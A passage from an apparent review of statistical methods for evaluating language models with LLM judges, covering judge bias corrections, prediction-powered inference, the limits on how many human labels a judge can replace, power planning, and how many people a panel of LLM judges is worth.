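When the judge has the same error rates on two models, the raw scores still rank them correctly. The difference between the scores is (a − b) times the true difference, so the judge in Lee and colleagues' example turns a 5-point lead into a 3-point one. When the error rates differ, the comparison has an additional error. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule that the error in a measured difference equals the difference between the two scores' biases.

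Crayton applied this rule to prompts instead of models. The study used questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist to test six models, and an automatic scorer flagged answers that made up facts about them. Across all prompts, the scorer agreed well with a second language model used as the reference, with an F1 of 0.92. But it wrongly flagged 3% of acceptable answers for one prompt and 33% for another. This spread could partly be chance, because there were so few answers per prompt. On matched questions, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of made-up facts by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt according to the scorer. According to the reference, the increase was 2.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

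Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where correcting the judge's scores made a comparison much worse. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge accepted Qwen's correct answers 38 percentage points more often than its incorrect ones (a − b = 0.38), but for Gemma the gap was only 9 points. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49), which is roughly 12.7 divided by Qwen's 0.38.

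A small labelled sample would have been safer. If the two models get different results on three questions in ten, marking both models' answers to about ten questions would give an error similar to the raw comparison's 17.5 points, and marking two would give an error similar to the corrected comparison's 38 points.

Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI with separate marks for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

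Fiedler recommends reporting a − b for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a corrected comparison. This check requires marks for every model, which removes much of the saving from sharing error rates. The check can also miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the difference in a − b between the two models was not statistically significant, and their true accuracies were almost identical, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

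A model that judges its own answers may be especially prone to this kind of error. Landesberg and Narayan found that the calibrated scores were 6.5 points too high when GPT-4o-mini marked its own code.

### Bounding the error rates

A developer who can't measure the judge's error rates may still know their rough range. If she is confident that the judge accepts between 85% and 95% of correct answers and between 20% and 40% of incorrect ones, a raw score of 60% implies a true accuracy somewhere between 36% and 62%. More verdicts will not narrow that range. If she instead commits to a single pair of values, a small mistake in them biases the corrected score. For example, assuming that the judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers when it really accepts 25% makes the corrected score 4.2 points too low at 50% accuracy. That bias is as large as the standard error of an estimate from 144 labels, and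 it stays the same however many answers the judge marks.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) stabilise an accuracy estimate by bounding the judge's two error rates. Their method chooses the accuracy and error rates that together best explain the human marks and the judge's verdicts, but allows only error rates within 75% Bayesian intervals calculated from the marked answers. These intervals are wide when there are few marks and narrow as more come in.

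On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, using bounds lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods without them, equivalent to having 1.1 times as many labels. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and setting separate bounds for each group lowered it by up to about 30%, equivalent to 1.4 times as many labels. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

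Shen and colleagues' theoretical analysis covers the simpler case of fixing each error rate at a single value. A wrong value reduces the variance but adds a bias that does not shrink with more data. It can therefore still give the better estimate in a small study, but in a study large enough that the squared bias exceeds the reduction in variance, the developer would do better to estimate the error rates freely.

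## Adding a judge's scores to human labels

A developer who has some human labels and many judge verdicts can base her estimate on the labels and use the verdicts only to reduce its sampling error, which avoids the bias of the raw judge score. The verdicts have no label equivalent of their own, because the method gives no estimate without labels. They multiply the effective number of labels she has, so 100 labels with the verdicts might give as precise an estimate as 120 labels without them.

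### Control variates and annotator noise

Before language models could act as judges, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, combined human labels with scores from automatic metrics such as ROUGE. ROUGE measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, and it was a poor substitute for a person. In their question-answering data, 56% of the distinct answers were correct but had a ROUGE score below 0.5, and for one system the correlation between the score and human judgement was only 0.31.

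They therefore used the metric as a control variate, a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the one being estimated and has a known average. ROUGE is computed automatically, so they could find its average over all the answers. If the answers that people marked have unusually high ROUGE scores, the sample probably contains too many good answers, and the estimate should come down a little. To make this correction, they rescaled the metric g to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all answers, then replaced each human mark y with y − αg, where α is the covariance between the metric and human judgement. The adjusted marks still have the right average, because g averages zero. The metric has to be computed on many more answers than people mark, or its average would be as uncertain as that of the human marks.

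The saving depends on two numbers. One is ρ, the correlation between the metric and the average mark that many people would give an answer. The other is the annotator noise ratio γ, which is the variance among different people's marks for the same answer, divided by the variance of the average mark across answers. In units of the latter, a single mark has a variance of 1 + γ. The adjustment removes ρ² of this and leaves the noise untouched. Dividing the old variance by the new one gives

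data efficiency = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

which is the factor by which the metric multiplies the number of marks.

Even with a perfect metric (ρ = 1), the data efficiency cannot exceed (1 + γ)/γ. Adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation at 1, so perfectly correlated scores can still all be too high or too low by the same amount. To find that amount, the researcher must compare the scores with human marks, each of which carries the full noise of one person's opinion. The table gives the noise ratios Chaganty and colleagues measured and the resulting caps.

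| What people judged | Noise ratio γ | Highest possible data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency of a summary | 1.23 | 1.8 |
| Overall quality of a summary | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Correctness of an answer | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| Redundancy in a summary | 0.61 | 2.6 |
| Editing needed to fix a summary | 0.36 | 3.8 |

With 2018 metrics, the measured data efficiency was between 1.08 and 1.15, which saves 7% to 13% of the human judgements. Chaganty and colleagues estimate that the same metrics would have reached 1.42 to 1.69 without annotator noise, and that a perfect metric with ordinary annotators would reach 2.38 to 7.25. The top of that last range is well above every cap in the table, probably because they simulated the perfect metric by averaging the two or three marks they had for each answer. That average includes the mark it is supposed to predict, along with that mark's noise.

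Asking people to edit a summary instead of rating it reduced the noise ratio by nearly two thirds. But an edit cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating, and the amount of editing measures something different from overall quality.

### Prediction-powered inference

PPI applies the same kind of correction to any automatic score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few expensive measurements and many machine-learning predictions. For the developer, the estimate is the judge's acceptance rate on the N answers that nobody has marked, minus the judge's average error on the n answers that her expert has marked:

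estimate = judge's rate on unmarked answers − (judge's rate on marked answers − expert's rate on marked answers)

Survey statisticians know this as the difference estimator. However bad the judge, it is unbiased as long as the marked answers are a random sample. Its variance has one term for each set of answers:

variance = Var(verdict)/N + Var(verdict − mark)/n

The first term is small when there are many verdicts. The second term is smaller than the variance of the marks alone only if the judge is good enough.

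Suppose the developer's model is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 85% of the correct answers and rejects 60% of the incorrect ones. The judge then accepts 76% of all answers and agrees with the expert on 80%. The expert's marks have a variance of 0.16. The difference between verdict and mark is 1 or −1 on the 20% of answers where they disagree and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.198. With 100 marks and unlimited verdicts, PPI is worth only 81 labels, so the developer would do better to use the 100 marks alone.

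Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this problem by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = expert's rate on marked answers + λ × (judge's rate on unmarked answers − judge's rate on marked answers)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The variance is lowest when

λ = Cov(verdict, mark) / [ (1 + n/N) × Var(verdict) ]

which is 0.36 for this judge with 100 marked and 900 unmarked answers. If the expert accepts 83 of the 100, and the judge accepts 80 of the same 100 but only 76% of the others, the marked answers were probably a little better than average. The original method lowers the estimate by the full four points, from 83% to 79%, and the tuned one lowers it to 81.6%.

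In practice the developer has to estimate λ from her marks. In large samples, the tuned method is never worse than using the labels alone, but in small samples it may be. She must also mark outputs from the model under test, so each new model needs its own set of marks. But the method still works well when the judge is poor. When Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models, the 95% intervals from tuned PPI contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every level of judge quality.

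### The sample efficiency factor

Substituting the best λ into the variance gives

variance = (p(1 − p)/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

where p is the model's accuracy and ρ is now the correlation between the judge's verdict and the expert's mark on the same answer. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, define the sample efficiency factor as the variance of a labels-only estimate divided by the variance of the estimate in question. It shows how many times more human labels a labels-only estimate would need to be as precise. For tuned PPI it is

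factor = 1 / (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

As the number of verdicts grows, N/(n + N) approaches 1 and the factor approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − ρ²). At that ceiling, 100 labels act like about 110 if the correlation is 0.3, 133 if it is 0.5, 196 if it is 0.7, and 526 if it is 0.9.

Chaganty and colleagues' formula has the same ceiling. Their correlation is with the average of many people's marks, while the one used here is with a single mark. Annotator noise in a single mark divides their squared correlation by 1 + γ, and putting the result into 1/(1 − ρ²) gives their data efficiency.

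For right-or-wrong marks and verdicts, the squared correlation is

ρ² = p(1 − p)(a − b)² / [ r(1 − r) ]

where a and b are the shares of correct and incorrect answers that the judge accepts, and r is the raw judge score. The judge in the example has a = 0.85, b = 0.40 and r = 0.76, so ρ² is about 0.18. With unlimited verdicts, 100 labels act like 122. With only 900 unmarked answers they act like 119, and this figure is the same whether the target is accuracy on the file or on the task. Arawjo gives an equivalent formula and recommends looking for a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4, which he equates to about 1.5 times the labels.

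The developer can also use the variance to plan how many human marks to collect. For a standard error of 3 points at 80% accuracy, she needs 178 marks without the judge and 146 with it. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates the number of human ratings in this way from the variance of a closely related estimator.

With unlimited verdicts, the label equivalent of tuned PPI equals that of the Rogan–Gladen correction plus the number of marks. For Lee and colleagues' judge and a model that is 70% accurate, 100 marks are worth 60 labels with the correction and 160 with tuned PPI.

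Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than tuned PPI when a developer has n randomly drawn answers with both a mark and a verdict, and N more with only a verdict. Three numbers, p, a and b, describe this situation completely. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, sets a minimum variance for any unbiased estimate, based on how strongly the probability of the observed data depends on the unknown numbers. Dorner and colleagues used computer algebra to work out the bound for p and found that it equals the variance of tuned PPI. Chaganty and colleagues had earlier proved a weaker result, that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance in the worst case.

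### Why a weaker judge can at most double the labels

The factor therefore depends on how high ρ² can be. Dorner and colleagues' main result is that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time but no more often than the model is right. The factor is then at most 2, however many verdicts the developer collects. They have in mind a newly released model that is better than any available judge.

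They prove the result by maximising ρ² over all the error rates a judge could have. A shorter argument starts from the developer's best guess at a single mark after seeing the verdict. She can follow the verdict, do the opposite, always guess "correct" or always guess "incorrect". Always guessing "correct" is wrong with probability 1 − p. Following the verdict is wrong at least as often, because the judge is right no more often than the model. The other two options are wrong at least half the time. So a judge no better than the model never improves on assuming that every answer is right.

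This limits how much of the variance the verdicts can explain. Within the answers that got the same verdict, write c for the share that are really correct. The marks in that group have a variance of c(1 − c), and the best guess about them is wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. Since the larger of the two is at least one half, the variance is at least half the error rate of the best guess. Averaged over both groups, the remaining variance is at least (1 − p)/2. Dividing by the original variance, p(1 − p), gives

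1 − ρ² ≥ 1/(2p)

so the factor can be at most 2p. For a model that is 80% accurate, the limit is 1.6. It approaches 2 only when the model is nearly perfect.

Most judges fall well short of this limit. All the judges in the table agree with the expert on 80% of the answers from a model that is 80% accurate. The last column assumes unlimited verdicts.

| Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Raw judge score | 100 labels act like |
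|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 60% | 160 |
| 85% | 40% | 76% | 122 |
| 87.5% | 50% | 80% | 116 |
| 95% | 80% | 92% | 105 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 |

The most useful judge has a raw score 20 points too low. The expert's marks correct that bias, and because this judge rejects every incorrect answer, any answer it accepts is correct. The judge in the middle row is unbiased but less useful. The judge that accepts everything adds no information, though it agrees with the expert just as often.

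High agreement therefore does not guarantee a gain, even when the raw score is unbiased. Suppose a model is 95% accurate and the judge accepts 95% of its answers at random. The raw score is right on average and the judge agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, but its verdicts give no information about which answers are correct. Dorner and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* warns that a judge can look accurate just by accepting most answers from a good model.

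The difference a − b is a better guide. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at least 4p(1 − p)(a − b)² and, for a judge better than chance, at most a − b. For the example judge, a − b is 0.45, so ρ² must lie between 0.13 and 0.45, and its true value is 0.18. The factor was also usually much closer to the lower bound in their experiments.

The limit is lower still if the model is right on every question the judge gets right, rather than just more accurate on average. If each question has only two possible answers, the judge then makes every mistake the model makes, so it accepts all of the model's wrong answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that the factor is at most 9/8 in this case, so 100 labels are equivalent to about 112 at best. They cite earlier research in which better classifiers tended to be better question by question.

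If a judge's error rate is ε times the model's, adding its scores can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 2/ε, so the limit rises as the judge makes fewer mistakes. For a model that is 90% accurate and a judge that is right 95% of the time, ε is one half and the limit is 4. If that judge is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers, 100 labels with its scores are as useful as 253 labels without them.

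On tests with more than two options, the judge can pass this threshold even if it answers the questions slightly less accurately than the model. Suppose the developer uses the judge's own answers as the answer key, and the model is right 85% of the time and the judge 84%. If they choose different wrong options on another 4% of the questions, the judge correctly rejects the model's answers there too. Its verdicts are then correct 88% of the time, and the limit is 2.5 instead of 2.

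### Measured gains

Dorner and colleagues calculated ρ² for real models and judges and reported the resulting ceiling, 1/(1 − ρ²). With a limited number of verdicts, the developer would get somewhat less. On MMLU, they took published answers from the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024 and some others, and used one model's answers as the key for marking another's. The factor was often far below 2, and it reached 2 only when the best models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker one. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the less accurate Llama-3-70B.

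The results were better on MT-Bench, a test in which experts pick the better of two chatbot answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to 2 for some of the six models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the factor stayed below 2 even when the strongest model in the comparison judged the weakest.

These models are old, but the limit depends only on how the judge compares with the model under test, so it applies equally to a 2026 model that outperforms its judge.

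A judge that gives a graded score can help more than one that answers yes or no, because a yes or no discards the judge's uncertainty. In the example above, 89% of the accepted answers are correct. If the judge's confidence splits them into two equal groups, 97% and 82% correct, then 100 labels combined with the judge's scores are worth 126 labels alone, instead of 122.

Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU by scoring each model's answers with the probability that the judge, Llama-3.1-405B, gave them. The factor rose in every case, but it stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly less accurate. It rose just above 2 for Llama-3-70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge. The limit of 2 also holds for graded scores under a similar condition on the judge's accuracy, but the proof covers only PPI,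 not every unbiased estimator.

Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues (2024) measured the gains empirically in *AutoEval Done Right*. They split each dataset at random into labelled and unlabelled parts 250 times, ran the estimators on each split, and expressed the precision of tuned PPI as an effective sample size, which here is the same as a label equivalent. The last column of the table gives the ρ² that would produce the same gain with unlimited unlabelled data.

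| Quantity estimated | Source of the automatic scores | Gain in effective sample size | Implied ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of five image classifiers | Each classifier's own confidence | about 50% | 0.33 |
| Accuracy of seven protein models | Another protein model | about 50% | 0.33 |
| Strength ratings of six chatbots | GPT-4 | 20–25% | 0.17–0.20 |
| Win rate of GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | up to 50% | up to 0.33 |

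The image classifiers needed no judge because their own confidence predicted their mistakes well enough. In the protein experiment, the accuracy measure was the correlation between a model's predictions and laboratory measurements. The original PPI did worse than the labels alone, while the tuned version did no worse with any source of scores. A mediocre protein model still added about 10% to the effective sample size, and with a very poor one the method fell back to the labels alone.

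The chatbot comparisons came from the same MT-Bench collection that Dorner and colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent evidence about GPT-4 as a judge. Dorner and colleagues also surveyed earlier work and found that PPI rarely raised the effective sample size by more than 50% and never doubled it.

### Ways past the factor of two

Dorner and colleagues say the gain can be larger when judging is much easier than answering, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. If a judge is right about 99% of both the correct and the incorrect answers from a model that is 90% accurate, 100 labels are as useful as about 970 without the judge. The gain can also be larger when the developer has chosen a weak model because it is cheap to run. If the judge is right 95% of the time and the model 70% of the time, 100 labels are as useful as 458.

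The developer can also use stratified sampling, which means dividing her questions into groups, such as subjects, and estimating the accuracy of each separately. A judge that is worse than the model overall may still be better in some subjects, and the limit does not apply there. Dorner and colleagues looked for such cases among the 57 MMLU subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was higher in most subjects than for the test as a whole, but below 2 in every subject. When the stronger models judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama-3.1-405B. These factors are relative to a stratified sample of labels, which may itself give a more precise estimate than a simple random sample.

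The optimality theorem also treats the verdicts as a black box and leaves out the text of the questions. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes a method that first uses this text to fit a logistic regression, which identifies the comparisons between answers on which the judge is likely to agree with people. On a set of 5,360 comparisons, the judge's preferences correlated only weakly with human ones, and tuned PPI was barely better than the human labels alone. The new method had a clearly lower error than tuned PPI in every setting, with 100 to 500 human labels.

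If the developer wants to know which of two models is better, she can choose the two weights λ together to minimise the variance of the estimated difference in accuracy. Errors that the judge makes on both models then partly cancel out. But the best weight for a model depends on which model she compares it with, so each model gets several accuracy estimates, and the comparisons may not produce a consistent ranking.

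### Estimates that rest on assumptions

The theorem has to exclude biased estimators, because no limit would hold for them. A constant guess of 80% has no variance, and it has no error if the model happens to be 80% accurate. An unbiased estimator must be right on average whatever the model's accuracy and the judge's error rates are. A developer who makes an assumption about these quantities can get more from the judge's verdicts, but the estimate will be biased if the assumption is wrong.

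Shen and colleagues show how much she could gain if she knew the judge's error rates exactly. The variance of the best estimate is then p(1 − p)/n divided by 1 + (N/n)ρ², which makes the label equivalent n + Nρ². Each further verdict is worth ρ² of a label, however many she collects. For the example judge ρ² is 0.18, so 100 marks and 900 further verdicts are worth about 260 labels, and 10,000 further verdicts would raise this to nearly 1,900. Tuned PPI cannot exceed 122 labels with the same judge, however many verdicts it uses, because its information about the judge's errors comes only from the 100 marks. SSME, which looks for clouds in the scores of several classifiers, similarly exceeded a factor of 2 on many tasks by assuming that the clouds match the true classes.

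If she assumes the wrong error rate for the judge, adding its verdicts can make her estimate less accurate than using her labels alone. Suppose she has unlimited verdicts and assumes that the example judge accepts 40% of incorrect answers. If the true figure is 50%, her estimate is worth 81 labels, fewer than the number she has marked.

The assumption beats tuned PPI as long as her figure is within about eight points of the truth. She can't confirm that from her own marks, because only about 20 of the 100 marked answers are incorrect. Her estimate of the judge's acceptance rate for incorrect answers therefore has a standard error of 11 points.

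## Matching statistical power or human disagreement instead of error

A label equivalent is usually the size of the labelled sample whose error matches that of the estimate. Researchers can also match on other quantities, which changes the number. Two papers from September 2026 do this. One matches studies on their chance of detecting a difference, and the other estimates how many people per question a panel of 32 judges can replace.

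### The chance of detecting a difference

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. Suppose a developer's old model is known to be 70% accurate, and she will release a new one only if a two-sided test shows that it is more accurate. She accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. If the new model is 80% accurate, an accuracy estimate from n marks has a standard error of √(0.16/n). For a power of 80%, the 10-point difference must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which takes about 126 marks. With 40 marks, the power is only 35%.

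*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) puts the variance of tuned PPI into this calculation. With unlimited verdicts, a judge reduces the number of marks needed by a fraction ρ², the squared correlation between verdicts and marks. If ρ² is 0.4, the developer needs about 76 marks instead of 126, or 80 if she has only 1,000 answers in total.

For averages, matching power gives the same label equivalent as matching variance, because the number of labels affects power only through the standard error. The comparison is fair only if both tests have the same false positive rate. A test on raw judge scores can report differences very often because it also reports ones that do not exist.

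Arawjo used simulations to measure how much a judge adds to the tests in his evalstats software. His "effective human labels" curve shows how many labels a human-only study would need to detect a difference as often as a study that combines human labels with judge scores. Each simulated study had 1,000 items, of which 15 to 200 had human labels. He varied the quality of the judge, the type of score (right or wrong, a 1-to-5 rating, or a continuous score) and the size of the true difference, from 0.15 to 0.35 standard deviations. Some judges made errors of a similar size, while others were mostly right but occasionally far off. He ran 500 simulations for each combination.

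At a ρ² of 0.4, the judge multiplied the effective number of labels by 1.57 on average, and by at least 1.36. This is the basis of his advice to look for a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4, for about 1.5 times the labels. The theoretical ceiling, 1/(1 − ρ²), is 1.67, but it assumes unlimited judge scores. When the number of items is limited, the formula for the sample efficiency factor gives lower values:

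| Human labels among 1,000 items | ρ² = 0.2 | ρ² = 0.4 | ρ² = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.24 | 1.63 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 1.22 | 1.56 | 2.17 |
| 200 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Unlimited items | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.50 |

For a ρ² of 0.4, the formula gives an average of 1.59 over the eight label counts Arawjo tried, close to the 1.57 he measured. The limited number of items therefore explains most of the gap between 1.57 and the ceiling of 1.67.

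Whether a small gain from a judge is worth having depends on the price of a label. Arawjo considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use, and at that level the factor in his worst case was only 1.06. By the formula, a ρ² of 0.2 makes 100 labels among 1,000 items equivalent to 122. At $4,000 a label, the extra 22 would be worth $88,000, far more than most judges cost to run. When labels are cheap, even a good judge may not be worth setting up. With 30 human labels among 300 items, a ρ² of 0.4 adds the equivalent of only 17.

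When a developer compares two models on the same questions, the relevant correlation is between the difference in the judge's two verdicts and the difference in the expert's two marks. If a judge is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, and one model is 70% accurate, ρ² for that model is 0.60 and 100 labels are equivalent to up to 250. Suppose a second model is 74% accurate, the two models get different results on a fifth of the questions, and the judge's mistakes on their answers are unrelated. For the difference in accuracy, ρ² is only 0.41, and 100 questions marked for both models are equivalent to up to 170. The gain is larger if the judge tends to make the same mistake on both answers, because those mistakes cancel.

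### Planning the number of human and judge ratings

Kim turns the same variance formula into a planning tool. A researcher first works out n\*, the number of human ratings that would give the desired power without a judge. With N judge ratings, the number of human ratings needed is

n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n\* − ρ²/N)

In Kim's example, n\* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. With 400 judge ratings, the researcher needs 93 human ratings. With 2,000 judge ratings, she needs 65. She always needs at least n\*(1 − ρ²), or 60, however many judge ratings she collects. Extra judge ratings help little when the judge is poor. If n\* is 100 and ρ² is 0.1, going from 200 judge ratings to 400 reduces the human ratings needed only from 95 to 92.

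A researcher can save human ratings by sampling more heavily from the types of item for which the judge predicts those ratings less well. Kim found savings of up to 12.9% when ρ² was 0.8 for one type and 0.1 for the other, but barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

The researcher has to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and an estimate that is too high leaves the main study underpowered. If she plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, her 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge ratings are equivalent to 126 human ratings instead of the planned 200. A study designed for 80% power then has about 60%. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value of ρ² or checking the result over a range of plausible values.

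Small samples also give tuned PPI little evidence for choosing the judge's weight. If a developer marks 15 answers from a model that is 80% accurate, only about three of them will show how the judge treats incorrect answers. Arawjo set his software's minimum at 15 human labels for this reason, citing earlier findings that PPI can do worse than labels alone when there are very few labels. In his simulations, it was hardest to keep false positives near 5% without losing power at 15 labels. He recommends at least 30 labels for each model or condition.

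Above the minimum, evalstats stabilises the weight by redrawing the labelled answers 800 times. It moves the weight towards 1 if most redraws favour relying on the judge, and towards 0 if they do not. With 20 labels, this adjustment counts as much as the original estimate of the weight, and it counts for less as the number of labels grows. Evalstats also widens its intervals to allow for the remaining uncertainty in the weight.

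Complete agreement in a small sample is misleading too. If the judge and the expert agree on all 30 marked answers, PPI treats the judge as perfect, although the Wilson interval for their true agreement rate goes as low as 89%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers to the labelled set, one the judge wrongly accepts and one it wrongly rejects.

### High agreement and false positives

Many researchers check a judge against a sample of human ratings, report high agreement and then run their tests on the judge's scores alone. Arawjo shows how this can go wrong, using 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay from 1 to 5, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). He then averaged the scores of six judges from six providers. On 30 random essays per topic, the judges and the raters had a weighted kappa of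 0.66. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and by a common guideline, values above 0.6 are "substantial".

Tests on the judges' scores nevertheless found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The judges had scored essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and essays on another 0.06 points too low. With 30 human labels per topic and PPI, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the labelling with 300 different random samples, and the corrected analysis produced a false finding in 3.7% of them, the same rate as with the human labels alone.

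Agreement measures how closely the two sets of scores match item by item. A small bias in the judge's scores towards one group hardly affects agreement, but it makes comparisons between groups wrong, and a large study will detect it as a real difference. Suppose two models are both 80% accurate, and the judge's raw score is right for one and 3 points too high for the other. A test on the raw scores finds a false difference 41% of the time with a separate set of 1,000 questions for each model, and almost always with 10,000 each.

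In Arawjo's simulations with 1-to-5 ratings, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and their rate returned to normal only above 0.99. Noise lowers a judge's agreement but also makes its bias harder to detect. With right-or-wrong scores, higher kappa did reduce false positives, probably because noise cannot spread scores beyond 0 and 1. Even so, one judge with a kappa of 0.81 had a false-positive rate of about 37%.

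Bias can also hide a real improvement. In another example, with simulated scores, a new prompt improved written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter. The judge scored longer answers higher, so its raw scores showed no improvement. With 15 human labels per prompt, the corrected estimate was 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

### Counting people instead of questions

Kim and Arawjo treat the human rating, or the average of several, as the truth. But people often disagree about whether a comment is toxic or an answer is helpful, and a second person's rating of the same item then adds information. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, therefore proposed "rater equivalence", the smallest number of people whose combined judgement scores better than a classifier's. They draw human panels of increasing size from the available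 ratings and score each panel against other people's ratings. In one illustration, a classifier does better than one person and very slightly worse than two, so interpolation gives an equivalence of 1.96. The result depends on how the researchers combine the panel's ratings, because a poor method lowers the panel's score and so inflates the classifier's equivalence.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, similarly estimate how many people per item a panel of LLM judges is worth. They used 32 models from ten providers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and three tasks from ChaosNLI, a collection with 100 human labels for each item. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in AlphaNLI they choose which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations. Each model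 answered 1,000 items per task.

Their first measure compares the judges' answers with the spread of human answers. Suppose that for one item 60% of people choose the first label, 30% the second and 10% the third, while 28 judges choose the first and four the second. The squared distance between the two sets of shares is 0.275² + 0.175² + 0.1², or 0.116. One random person's answer has an expected squared distance from the human shares of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.54, and averaging the answers of m people reduces this to 0.54/m. On this item the 32 judges are therefore worth 0.54/0.116, or between four and five people. Li and colleagues average both quantities over all items before dividing, and find that the panel is worth 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI.

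Adding judges barely helps because they share many of their errors. On MNLI, the average squared error of m judges drawn at random from the pool is about 0.189 + 0.245/m. Only the second term shrinks as m grows, while the error of m people, 0.454/m, shrinks towards zero. The table applies the same calculation to all three tasks, using the paper's published results. Its last row assumes that further judges would resemble the existing ones.

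| Number of judges | MNLI: worth in people | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Five judges give at least about three quarters of the value of all 32. The choice of judges can matter more than their number. On MNLI, Li and colleagues replaced two of the five most accurate judges with less accurate ones that made different errors, and the new panel was worth about 2.5 people, more than all 32 judges. But they chose and tested the panel on the same items, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

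### Why diversity gives a higher number

Their second measure asks how varied the judges' errors are. By this measure, the same panel is worth 4.2 people on MNLI and 6.5 on the other two tasks. Li and colleagues calculate how similar each pair of judges' errors are, on a scale where 1 means identical errors up to a scale factor and 0 means unrelated ones. They then square the similarities and average them. If the average is q, k judges have an effective diversity of

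k / (1 + (k − 1)q)

They convert this number into people by finding the size of a simulated human panel with the same diversity, which hardly changes it.

Squaring makes moderate similarities look small. On MNLI, the average squared similarity was 0.212, for which the formula gives 4.2. The average unsquared similarity was about 0.44, which gives 2.2. The unsquared similarity determines how much of the judges' error remains when a researcher averages their answers.

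Squaring also hides whether errors cancel. For example, two panels of four judges might label items on which people are split evenly between two labels. In the first panel, judges 1 and 2 always give the same answer, as do judges 3 and 4; in the second, each of these pairs always gives opposite answers. If the two pairs are unrelated to each other, both panels have a diversity of 2. But the second panel splits evenly on every item and so matches the human shares exactly, while the first has the same error as two people. The diversity measure also leaves out the size of each judge's errors, so adding an inaccurate judge can increase diversity while making the combined answer worse.

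The same gap appeared on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, where another panel of 32 judges was worth 1.5 people by error and 2.8 by diversity.

### Independent votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures something else again. The study treats the majority human label as the right answer and asks how many judges with unrelated errors would carry as much information as the actual panel. The formula applies the design effect to judges instead of questions:

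effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' right-or-wrong errors. Nine judges from seven model families had a φ of 0.391 on MNLI, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. The figures for SNLI and AlphaNLI were 2.35 and 2.48. With the same φ, five judges would give 1.95 votes, and no number of judges could give more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Li and colleagues applied the formula to their 32 judges and also found about two votes on each task.

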